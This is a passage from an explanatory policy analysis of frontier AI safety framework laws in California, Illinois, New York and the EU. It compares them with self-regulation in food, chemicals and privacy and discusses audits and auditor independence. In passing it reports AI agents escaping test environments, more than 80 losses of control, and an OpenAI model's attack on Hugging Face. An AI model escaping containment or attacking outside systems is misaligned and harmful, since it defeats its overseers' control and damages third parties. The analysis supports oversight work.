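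The new condition appeared two months after the Deep Think dispute. It is defensible, because a full assessment after every improvement would take up staff who could be testing something more dangerous, and Google DeepMind may use lighter tests to check whether a model remains below its thresholds. But it makes the duty harder to enforce, because it depends on what the company believes rather than on performance.

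OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework when it published the legal document, so its voluntary promises remained, but the law now covered different promises. Anthropic, by contrast, weakened its voluntary policy by dropping the promise to pause, though it also began publishing risk reports that give readers more information.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a dangerous level. This fits the prediction that developers would avoid burdensome promises. Meanwhile, frameworks now cover more risks and describe more procedures. Together, these changes resemble what the incentive model suggests for a law that requires disclosure but lets developers choose their safeguards.

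### How much the laws caused

The laws' effect can't be tested against a control group, because all the leading American developers faced the same laws at the same time. The four companies without frameworks are a poor substitute, because they differ from those developers in their governments, their resources and the ability of their models.

Other things changed at the same time. Models became much better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which gave developers a reason to revise their cyber safeguards whatever California required. Competition intensified, and Anthropic's leaders cited it as a reason for dropping the pledge to pause. Weak frameworks existed before the law, as SaferAI's median of 18% shows, so the threat of fines can't have created the problem.

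Developers can now show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues note that this framework must meet specified criteria for risk management. OpenAI uses the same legal document for both the European code and California's SB 53, so some of its contents may have little to do with the California law.

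Anthropic and OpenAI both cover harmful manipulation in their compliance documents, probably because of the European code rather than SB 53. According to the Future of Life Institute, the code requires companies to address four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. SB 53 does not list manipulation among the causes of catastrophic risk. Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it announced its compliance framework in December, but the March 2026 version includes it, as does OpenAI's legal document.

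Anthropic and OpenAI probably wrote some passages because of SB 53. Both use figures of more than 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage, which closely match the California statute. OpenAI also uses the statute's term "critical safety incident" and says it is responsible for complying with the law. These passages are evidence that the law changed what developers write, but weaker evidence that it changed how they test or protect their models.

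It is harder to say why developers weakened their promises. If legal risk was the cause, they would have weakened the documents the law required them to follow and left their voluntary policies alone. OpenAI's two documents fit this pattern. Anthropic, however, weakened a voluntary policy that it probably never had a legal duty to follow, a decision that competition explains better than legal risk does.

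Supporters of the laws can reply that a comparison with the strongest voluntary policies misses much of the benefit, because other developers had weaker ones. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would formalize what it and many other developers already did. For those companies, a thin legal document may add little. By contrast, Gallagher reports that xAI's first draft framework, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and that the fuller version came six months after the deadline the company had set itself under the Seoul commitments.

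xAI published that fuller version before SB 53 became law, so the statute can't take direct credit for it. But the episode shows what a legal duty adds. In 2025, xAI could miss its own deadline by half a year and face only criticism. Since January 2026, a large frontier developer that published only placeholders would risk a fine for failing to publish a compliant document. Even Anthropic's and OpenAI's legal documents, for all their vague wording, go well beyond that.

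## Results where other industries write their own safety rules

The framework laws are too recent to show whether they make disasters less likely, but governments have required other industries to write their own safety plans for decades. Results have been most encouraging where a regulator checked the plans or could measure the harm, but California can do little of either under SB 53.

### Enforced self-regulation

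SB 53 resembles a proposal that the criminologist John Braithwaite made in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). He argued that governments could never afford enough inspectors to control large companies, and that one set of rules for all companies would be either too vague to enforce or too rigid to suit many of them. He wanted each company to write its own rules and the state to punish it for breaking them.

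Braithwaite interviewed executives at drug companies and found that the companies often inspected themselves more thoroughly than the government did. At one Australian subsidiary of an American firm, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit.

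He did not assume that companies would use this knowledge in the public interest, so his proposal included several controls:

- A regulator would approve each company's rules, or send them back if they were too lax.
- The rules would have to meet minimum standards set by the legislature.
- Citizens' groups could comment on the rules before the regulator approved them.
- Each company would have an internal compliance group. If managers overruled it, its director would have to tell the regulator or face criminal charges.
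- The penalty for having no rules could be higher than the penalty for breaking them.

Ayres and Braithwaite included a revised version of the proposal in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*.

SB 53 has none of these controls. No official approves a framework before it takes effect, and nobody has to tell the state when managers overrule the safety team.

Coal mining shows how the full system might work. American mines wrote their own plans for supporting roofs and controlling dust, and a federal agency approved them. Most approvals took a couple of working days, though an innovative plan could take up to 30. Protests by local miners sometimes led the agency to reverse its approval of a roof plan. But Braithwaite thought the maximum level of coal dust should be national and "nonnegotiable", and that a mine that couldn't meet it should close.

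Braithwaite admitted that companies would try to write rules that helped them evade the law, and that he had "no satisfactory answer" to this. He replied in part that companies also find loopholes in rules the government writes, and that short, specific rules for one company would be harder to evade than complex rules for all companies. This argument supports SB 53 less strongly because the law doesn't require a developer's rules to be specific. Braithwaite concluded that only evidence could settle the question.

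### Management-based regulation

A government that wants cleaner meat can require plants to install a particular machine, limit the bacteria in the finished product, or require each plant to write a plan for controlling contamination. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gave the third approach its name. The term covers a wider range of laws than Braithwaite's proposal, including some under which no official approves the plan and some under which the company doesn't have to follow it.

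They expect the approach to be most useful when two conditions hold. The government can't cheaply measure the result it wants, so it can't simply set a limit on bacteria or accidents. Companies also differ too much, or their technology changes too fast, for one machine or method to suit them all. Even then, the government has to be able to check the planning, the follow-through, or both, and penalize companies that do it badly.

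A duty to follow the plan can discourage companies from planning carefully. Coglianese and Lazer give an example in which a company sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change that saves it $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 on average, so the company will do it voluntarily if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a hazard that the government will force the company to fix for $2 million, planning loses the company $100,000 on average, so it would rather not plan.

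SB 53 requires a developer to do some planning but largely lets it decide how hard to look for dangers. Coglianese and Lazer predicted that when a regulator can't evaluate the planning, companies will tend to adopt plans that "minimize the firms' costs rather than maximize net societal benefits". Critics of SB 53 made much the same prediction 22 years later.

Requiring plans, even weak ones, may also lead companies to find improvements that pay for themselves. Without the requirement, a company may ignore a risk because it expects studying it to cost more than it would gain. For example, a developer that has to describe how it manages its own use of AI agents might discover that some of them have passwords they don't need, and remove those passwords at almost no cost.

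### Plans to use fewer toxic chemicals

Massachusetts relied on this argument when it required factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less. A state-authorized planner has to certify each plan, but the factory doesn't have to publish it or carry it out. Even so, about 80% of the factories in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. SB 53, by contrast, requires developers to publish and follow their plans, but nobody certifies them.

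*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provides the best evidence on such laws. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, Bennear compared plants under these laws with plants elsewhere. Plants that had to plan reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more than the other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process so that it needed less of a chemical.

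*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* followed nearly 6,500 facilities over 16 years and found that state pollution-prevention programs cut annual releases by 11% to 15%. This is a rough guide to the effect of requiring plans, because the study also covered programs that didn't require them. The average doesn't show whether facilities kept finding improvements or stopped after the easy ones.

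An earlier paper on the same programs, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, found a reduction of 24% in states that adopted them early but only 5% in states that adopted them late. Technical assistance and outreach worked best, so some of the benefit probably came from officials who showed factories how to use fewer chemicals. California would find it harder to help frontier developers this way, because they know more about their models than the state does.

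A legal duty may still matter. The federal government also ran a voluntary program, called 33/50 after its targets of cutting toxic releases by 33% and then 50%. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found that joining it was not associated with the fall in releases.

All these results depend on factories releasing toxic chemicals every year and reporting how much. The figures are imperfect because factories estimate the amounts themselves and federal officials check few of the reports. But researchers can still use them to compare thousands of plants before and after a law takes effect.

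Coglianese and Nash reviewed research on this and similar approaches in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. They concluded that these approaches can improve companies' environmental performance, but are unlikely to do so enough, or reliably enough, to be the "mainstay" of environmental protection.

### Hazard plans in food and chemical plants

In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture issued a rule requiring meat and poultry plants to write and follow hazard plans. A plant has to identify what could contaminate the food at each stage, choose the points where it can control each hazard, and set a limit for each point. For instance, it might require an oven to reach a certain temperature and record the temperature of every batch. The department doesn't approve the plan in advance, but its inspectors are always at the plants and can see the records.

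According to Coglianese and Lazer, the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44. In 42, the plant's analysis of its hazards was incomplete. The reviews covered slightly less than 1% of the plants, so the rate across all plants may have been different. But they show how easily a poor plan can remain in use when officials only check whether the company follows it. The inspectors at the plants couldn't judge the plans, and officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review them all.

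Food nevertheless became safer. The department found that Salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning, was about 10% to 60% less prevalent than before, depending on the kind of meat. The plans may not be the only cause, because the department also set its own limits for Salmonella and tested samples. Even a plant with a weak plan had to pass the department's tests, and SB 53 has no such tests for frontier developers.

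The Food and Drug Administration required similar plans from fish processors but inspected the plants less thoroughly. It visited each one only once a year and usually checked a single product. About half the time, the plant wasn't making that product during the visit, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still didn't comply with it.

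Coglianese and Lazer also point out that, although hazard plans are meant to draw on a company's knowledge of its own operations, the hazards that only its experts can spot are the easiest to leave out.

Chemical plants are a better comparison for the kind of harm SB 53 addresses. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. American regulators responded with two sets of rules that require companies to work out what could go wrong and to write and follow procedures to prevent it. The first set, from 1992, covers more than 25,000 facilities, and the second, from 1996, covers more than 15,000. Inspectors can arrive unannounced to check whether a plant has an adequate plan and follows it.

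Major chemical disasters are too rare to show whether the rules work, so people look at smaller losses. Coglianese and Lazer report that damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. This is weak evidence, because the first rule came halfway through the period and the second near its end. They also report general agreement that the rules improved safety practices, and both industry and unions supported the rules.

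### Published promises and published grades

The closest parallel to SB 53 is another California law, the California Online Privacy Protection Act. Since 2004, it has required commercial websites that collect personal information about Californians to post a privacy policy and follow it. The policy must cover certain topics, such as the kinds of information the site collects and the kinds of companies it shares it with. The act doesn't limit what a site may collect or share, and no official approves the policy.

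The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also treats a broken privacy promise as a deceptive business practice. In 2004, it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading program Hooked on Phonics. The company had promised not to share customers' information, but rented it to marketers and later changed its policy. The FTC objected both to the broken promise and to applying the new policy to information collected under the old one. Gateway settled and gave up the few thousand dollars it had earned from the rentals.

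Penalties can become much larger if a company breaks its promises again. In 2012, Facebook settled an FTC privacy case by agreeing to an order about its future conduct. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had violated that order, so the penalty enforced a government order and not just the company's own promises.

This approach has the same weakness as SB 53, because a company can avoid breaking its promises by making them vague. If Gateway's original policy had read, "We may share your information with selected partners," the company could have rented out the same data without breaking its promise. Customers were also unlikely to punish it for vague wording, because privacy policies take so long to read. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American internet user would need about 200 hours a year to read the policy of every site they visited.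 It is also hard to tell whether the policies protected anyone, because people whose data is misused often don't know which company it came from.

There are only a few safety frameworks, and specialists at groups such as the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute read them closely. A vague framework is therefore more likely than a vague privacy policy to attract criticism.

Restaurant hygiene grades are much easier to use, because diners can compare an A with a C without reading anything else. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the letter grade that government inspectors gave them at their latest health inspection. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%, and the result became a standard argument for disclosure.

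That finding didn't hold up when Daniel Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis with more data in 2019. They found that a major Salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, so admissions also fell afterwards in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

*Evaluating Environmental Policies* (Bennear and Coglianese 2004) describes a similar case, in which sulfur dioxide fell faster in American counties under stricter air-quality rules than in others. But when the economist Michael Greenstone accounted for other differences between the counties, he found that the rules' effect was small and generally not statistically significant.

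### How frontier AI compares

The table compares these cases with SB 53.

| Case | Who judges whether the plan or practice is good enough | How often harm occurs, and whether anyone can measure it | Whether outsiders can compare companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-chemical plans in Massachusetts | A planner authorized by the state | Every year; factories report their releases | By releases, but the plans are secret |
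| Hazard plans for meat | Federal reviewers, often years later | Often; laboratories can test for bacteria | Not from the plans alone |
| Hazard plans for chemicals | Federal and state inspectors | Disasters are rare, smaller accidents are not | Only partly, from accident records |
| Website privacy policies | Nobody in advance | Often, but victims may not know the cause | In theory, but few people read them |
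| Restaurant grades | Government inspectors | Often; hospitals record some of the illness | Easily |
| SB 53 frameworks | Nobody in advance | Catastrophes are very rare; models escape their developers' controls more often | Specialists can, with difficulty |

Frontier AI meets the two conditions under which Coglianese and Lazer recommend requiring plans. The state can't directly measure how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe. Developers train broadly similar models, but their methods change so fast that a law requiring a specific safeguard could soon be out of date.

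Approving plans in advance is also more practical for AI because there are few developers. Coglianese and Lazer note that advance approval becomes too expensive when there are many sites, and the chemical rules cover tens of thousands. If California reviewed the five frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published, and each took as long to review as the most innovative mining plans, it would need only 150 working days in total. AI frameworks might well take longer and require scarcer expertise.

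Other conditions are much less favourable for AI. Factories could save money by using fewer chemicals, so many carried out plans they were free to ignore. An AI developer may also find some cheap improvements, but a safeguard that delays a release or turns away customers costs it money. Coglianese and Lazer think that when safeguards are costly, the government has to make companies both plan and carry out their plans. SB 53 is reasonably strong at making developers carry out their plans, but weak on the planning itself.

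The greatest difference is that AI catastrophes are rare. Suppose the chance of one is 2% a year and a law cuts it to 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe then rises from 82% to 90%, so such a decade would be likely with or without the law. By contrast, if a food rule cut Salmonella from 20% of samples to 10%, officials who tested 1,000 samples before the rule and 1,000 after would find it in about 200 and then about 100, and would know within months that contamination had fallen.

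This affects companies as well as researchers. A meat plant with a bad safety plan will probably fail a test eventually, and its managers can learn from the result. But an AI developer could follow an inadequate framework for years without anything going wrong, and its managers might take that as proof that the framework was good enough.

One partial solution, drawn from the chemical industry, is to count smaller failures. OpenAI's more than 80 reported losses of control during testing would be a start, and a state that collected such figures from every developer could see whether they fell after a change in the rules. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report most of these events. The figures would also be a poor measure of some of the worst risks, because a developer could stop its agents from escaping their test environments and still release a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

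## Minimum standards, audits and regulators

An outsider can check whether a developer follows its safety framework or whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a developer promises to withhold any model that takes control of all 50 networks in a simulated test, and then releases one that takes control of 45. An auditor who checks only compliance will find nothing wrong. To object, the auditor would need authority to judge the threshold. Most of the checks American lawmakers have added or proposed cover compliance. The European Union also judges quality, and California officials now want to do the same.

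### The audit that California dropped

Legislators removed from SB 53 an annual audit that would mainly have checked compliance. According to the July 2025 analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor would have judged whether the developer had followed its own protocol, and would have listed any instance where the protocol was not "stated clearly enough" to tell.

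That list could have exposed vague promises. If a developer had promised only to "consider appropriate measures" against cyberattacks, the auditor could have reported that nobody can check it. The bill still required "specific detail" at that stage, so the Attorney General could have used the finding as evidence of a violation. But a clear promise to withhold only models that take over all 50 networks would have passed.

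The public would have learned little from these audits, because the developer would have kept the full report and the Attorney General would have received a summary and published anonymized information from it. An auditor that broke the rules could have been liable for up to $10,000.

The committee set the start date at 2030 to give the auditing industry four years to grow. It argued that governments should help create markets that serve the public when private demand is too weak. It also hoped for auditors who could evaluate whether developers used "appropriate methodologies" to reduce catastrophic risk, but its amendment didn't give them that task.

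### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 will introduce audits two years earlier than California had planned. The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it.

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, a company must hire an outside auditor every year. The text from the Illinois General Assembly lets the developer choose the auditor, subject to these conditions:

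- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models.
- Neither company may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may not make any payment depend on the results.

The auditor doesn't need a state licence. In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, names as likely candidates the four largest accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and a coalition of smaller research organizations that includes METR.

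The auditor checks the developer against the section of the act that contains the framework duty. That section also covers transparency reports, summaries of internal risk, misleading statements and redactions, so the auditor must check more than whether the company kept its promises. The auditor should report a framework that omits one of the ten required topics, or a passage redacted without a valid reason.

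The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for carrying out the framework have enough power. For example, the auditor could report that sales managers overruled the head of safety on two releases. This part of the audit comes closest to judging quality, because it covers how well the company is organized to keep its promises, but the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the promised safeguards are strong enough.

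Cooley (2026) describes the audits as part of a shift towards making companies show that their risk processes work as intended. This improves on SB 53, but each developer still decides what its processes are intended to do. One company could set its threshold at 5 networks and another at 45, and both could pass the audit.

### Who reads the audit report

The auditor sees the unredacted framework and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

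Illinois officials can request access to the report, but the act again lets the developer redact it. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. The act does exempt unredacted reports the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. The Attorney General could probably demand an unredacted report in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

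The developer redacts the report after the auditor has finished, so the auditor can't check the redactions. Suppose the auditor reports that the developer released a model without a required test, and the developer blacks this out as a trade secret. The next year's auditor could object, since the audit covers the rules on redaction, but the state's response might be delayed by a year.

The delay could be longer, because the audit clause sets no deadline for finishing the report. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor would also have to decide what an ambiguous framework requires. The act doesn't make the auditor's interpretation binding on the developer or the Attorney General.

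Even a redacted report could affect business. DLA Piper says it is not yet clear whether published audits will affect companies that build products on the audited models. If a bank's suppliers had to use models with clean audits, a bad report could cost a developer more than the act's maximum penalty of $3 million for a repeat violation.

### New York's office

New York does not require audits, but the office created by the RAISE Act within the Department of Financial Services could use its rulemaking power to make vague frameworks more precise. The office would have no clear power to order a developer to lower its threshold, even one as high as 45 networks out of 50.

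The New York Department of Financial Services has more authority over the banks and insurers it already supervises than over AI developers. Its cybersecurity rules require those companies to use specific protections, such as multi-factor authentication, whereas the RAISE Act lets developers choose their own.

Two New York bills would add outside verification. The Assembly's *A. 11636* would require large developers to get an annual report on their compliance with their frameworks, and from 2029 they could hire only verifiers accredited by the office. The office would also set the report's minimum content and decide which redactions to allow in the published summary. These provisions address two weaknesses of the Illinois law, the lack of licensing and the developer's control over redactions. The Senate's similar *S. 10373* would give verifiers access to everything the developer submits to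 the office and unredacted copies of everything the developer publishes.

Both New York bills are proposals about compliance. Massachusetts legislators have considered a similar audit requirement in bill H 5227, and Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to reduce that risk as well as describe how they manage it. The act presumes systemic risk in any such model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

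A developer can show that it complies by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter requires a framework that includes:

- measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached;
- the safeguards the developer expects to need at each tier, and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable;
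- an estimate of when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far;
- the points during development when it will evaluate a model;
- the people responsible for managing risk, and the process for updating the framework.

A signatory may continue developing or selling a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for error. It must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it can't find any or the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe.

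The developer still proposes its own tiers, but it must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted framework and any updates within five business days of confirming them. The office, which is part of the Commission, can then ask whether the tiers and safeguards are adequate. If a developer set its cyber tier at 45 networks out of 50, officials could demand the evidence behind that figure, test the model themselves or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

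Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $47 billion could be fined up to $1.41 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, including start-ups too small to need a framework in California.

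The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the act and show the Commission that its alternative way of doing so is adequate. A developer therefore can't avoid duties under the act by promising less, as it can under SB 53.

The Commission has to decide what "acceptable" means, and the code sets no figure such as 5 networks out of 50. The Commission also hasn't had the power to fine for long enough to show how strict it will be. The act covers models offered in Europe, so it might not cover a developer that used a dangerous model only inside its Californian offices.

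European decisions could nevertheless make California's law stricter in practice. OpenAI uses one public document for both jurisdictions. If the EU's AI Office persuaded OpenAI to add a stricter safeguard to that document, California's Attorney General could sue the company for failing to apply it.

### SB 813 and AB 1405

In September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws intended to build up the auditing profession. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 provides for standards that auditors can use. Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor, so the title of CBS News' report on them, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, overstates what they do.

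*SB 813* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains the bill as it stood in July. A commission of industry representatives, academics, public officials and others would write two kinds of standard. A "minimum compliance standard" would help auditors decide whether an AI system complies with state law. An "advanced safety standard" would identify systems that go substantially further. Especially qualified auditors, called independent verification organizations, would apply the advanced standards.

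The minimum compliance standard can do little about weak frameworks because it is based on existing law, and SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. The commission could tell auditors how to check that a framework covers all ten topics, but SB 53 contains no limit on dangerous capabilities for them to apply.

An advanced standard could address quality, because the commission would have to consider whether safeguards are adequate and whether the remaining risk is appropriate. For example, such a standard could require safeguards to block 99% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack. But under the July version, failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable.

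A developer could make an advanced standard binding on itself. If its framework said, "We will deploy only models that meet California's advanced safety standard," SB 53 would require it to keep that promise. A developer that didn't want this obligation could leave the promise out. Customers could also insist on the standard in their contracts.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise to set standards for fields as different as health care and cybersecurity. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's usual rulemaking procedures, which include public comment and court review. The committee suggested more staff, working groups and a link to those procedures. For frontier models, whether the commission has to follow them will matter more if a later law makes the standards compulsory.

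### The November 2026 recommendations

On 18 November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which it wrote with advice from four outside experts. The Governor said the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for AI companies. Independent organizations would test models and verify compliance during training, development and deployment.

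These recommendations would provide checks on both compliance and quality. If the baseline required safeguards at 5 networks out of 50, a developer could set its threshold at 3 but not at 45. A developer whose model failed the state's test would no longer benefit from raising its own threshold just before a release. As in the two-developer game, a strict minimum enforced by the state would also stop careful developers from losing business to careless ones.

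According to CalMatters, the report also recommends that the state license auditors, and it could revoke the licence of any auditor that lacked independence or technical expertise. The state would also consider assigning auditors to developers, so that companies couldn't choose their own.

Other recommendations would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and to report more kinds of incident. The wider definition matters more than the deadline, because SB 53 didn't require a report on the Hugging Face attack. Faster reports would not show whether a framework was good enough, but reports of repeated escapes from test environments would be strong evidence that a developer's safeguards didn't work.

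The state could also order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Large developers would have to show in advance that they could shut down their models. A shutdown order would be useful when a framework had already failed, either because the developer ignored it or because it was too weak. But the order could not shut down copies of a model that people had already downloaded, which was also a common objection to SB 1047.

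The report recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could then cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. SB 53 sets no such cap, so a developer could describe an approach without one.

All of these recommendations need legislation, and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with them on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", a phrase that leaves out the baseline standards and compulsory verification.

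Some of the same ideas appear in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, large developers would hire a licensed verification organization twice a year to check whether they comply and whether their frameworks are adequate. A federal centre would receive the results and could refer cases to the Attorney General.

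*The Frontier Act*, a draft bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan dated 22 July 2026, defines a critical safety incident more broadly than SB 53. Its definition includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is killed or injured. That would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack.

### Whether the science is ready

In a letter opposing AB 1405, four industry groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. Commenters on the California working group's draft in 2025 also complained that evaluators lacked standards and had trouble getting access to models.

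This objection is much weaker when auditors check whether a developer followed its framework than when they judge whether the framework is good. An auditor with access and technical knowledge can check compliance without any new science. For example, if a framework bars the release of any model that takes control of five networks in testing, the auditor can read the test result, find the release date and see whether the developer kept its promise.

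It is harder to decide whether 5 is the right number. Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 attempts to misuse a model and its safeguards block 990. Even if those attempts are a fair sample, the true block rate could plausibly be between about 98.2% and 99.5%. More skilled attackers might do much better than the auditor, and nobody knows exactly how much damage each successful attempt would do. The test result is therefore not enough evidence for a regulator to promise that the model is safe.

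Regulators can reject some frameworks without settling all of this. A regulator that can't choose confidently between thresholds of 5 and 8 may be able to show that 45 is too high. It could also begin with requirements that depend less on uncertain predictions, such as keeping records of every agent's actions and testing an environment's isolation before using it.

Delaying an audit requirement until auditors are ready may also slow their training, because few firms will train specialists for audits that nobody has to buy. Illinois's deadline gives firms a reason to start, but a deadline can also lead to superficial audits if demand grows faster than expertise. In the meat industry, poor safety plans remained in use even at plants with inspectors always on site, so who does the checking matters as well as how often they do it.

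### Auditors who depend on developers

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that reports too many problems. Illinois forbids payments that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor may still worry about next year's contract. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with developers, according to CalMatters.

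Large accounting firms depend less on any single client, but they may want to sell that client other services. Illinois bans a financial interest between an auditor and the developer it audits but doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earned $20 million a year advising a developer could also earn $1 million auditing it.

There is good evidence that how auditors are hired and paid affects what they report. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For another group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories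 reduced their pollution.

California's proposal to assign auditors follows the same logic. It would be harder to do for AI, because only a few organizations may be qualified, and an official can't recheck a judgment about catastrophic risk as easily as a pollution reading. The state could still ask a second auditor to repeat some tests.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed another safeguard, under which independent evaluators would see its unredacted risk reports and most capable models, then publish any disagreements with the company's conclusions. They would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise generally be free to criticize the company. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding. Such a review could expose a weak framework even if the state had set no threshold, but the review itself would not oblige the developer to accept the criticism.

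### Costs and established companies

In a letter opposing the Massachusetts bill, the technology trade associations CCIA and SIIA (2026) said its annual audits raised "significant practical and implementation concerns". Audits cost money and take up safety staff's time, and giving outsiders access to secret material creates a security risk. Each state could also ask for a slightly different report.

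An audit fee is unlikely to be a serious burden for a large frontier developer. A $5 million audit would take 1% of annual revenue at a company earning $500 million and about 0.01% at one earning $47 billion. States could avoid duplicate audits by accepting a single report. Delay could be a much larger burden. A test that every model had to pass before deployment could hold up a release for weeks, which Illinois's annual audit does not do. That delay would be worthwhile only if the test found enough problems that the developer had missed.

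Established companies could gain from stricter rules, because a fixed compliance cost hurts smaller competitors more and the largest developers already have safety teams that can deal with auditors. The $500 million revenue threshold protects start-ups, but not a company that has just grown past it.

OpenAI's August 2026 request to strengthen SB 53 fits this suspicion, because the company had opposed the law before its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had already strengthened its safeguards after the attack, so the monitoring duty it proposed would impose similar costs on its competitors. Supporting the change could also improve its reputation while it faced a state investigation.

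Those motives don't make the request bad policy. Other developers' agents had escaped too, and a developer that monitors its agents carefully shouldn't be at a competitive disadvantage to one that doesn't. It is better to judge the rule by whether it would also restrain OpenAI. A monitoring duty in the statute would, because OpenAI couldn't remove it by rewriting its framework. The request would have done much less about weak thresholds, since OpenAI would still have set its own thresholds for other risks.

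Companies also influence which rules pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the strictest state bills have failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. Lawmakers should therefore be cautious if a developer supports audits of whether it keeps its promises but opposes any outside judgment of the promises themselves. Anthropic has gone further than supporting such audits. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by outsiders and for the power to block models that fail.

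### Gaps and remedies

The table matches the main weaknesses of the framework laws with the additions that address them.

| Gap | Remedy | Checks whether the framework is followed or good enough | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody routinely checks whether a developer keeps its promises | Annual independent audits | Followed | Law in Illinois, from 2028; proposed in New York and Massachusetts |
| A promise is too vague to check | An auditor's list of unclear passages | Whether anyone can tell if it is followed | Dropped from SB 53 |
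| | Rules on how much detail a framework needs | Whether anyone can tell if it is followed | New York's office could probably adopt them |
| A framework is clear but too weak | Review by the EU's AI Office, with fines of up to 3% of turnover | Both | In force in the European Union |
| | Voluntary advanced safety standards | Good enough | Provided for in California's SB 813 |
| | Compulsory baseline standards | Good enough | Recommended in California |
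| A developer weakens a threshold before a release | A minimum that the developer can't change | Good enough | Recommended in California |
| Auditors depend on the companies they check | A public registry with standards for independence | Supports both checks | Law in California under AB 1405 |
| | Licences, and auditors assigned by the state | Supports both checks | Recommended in California |
| Officials see only a redacted audit report | A right to the full report | Supports both checks | Not explicit in Illinois |
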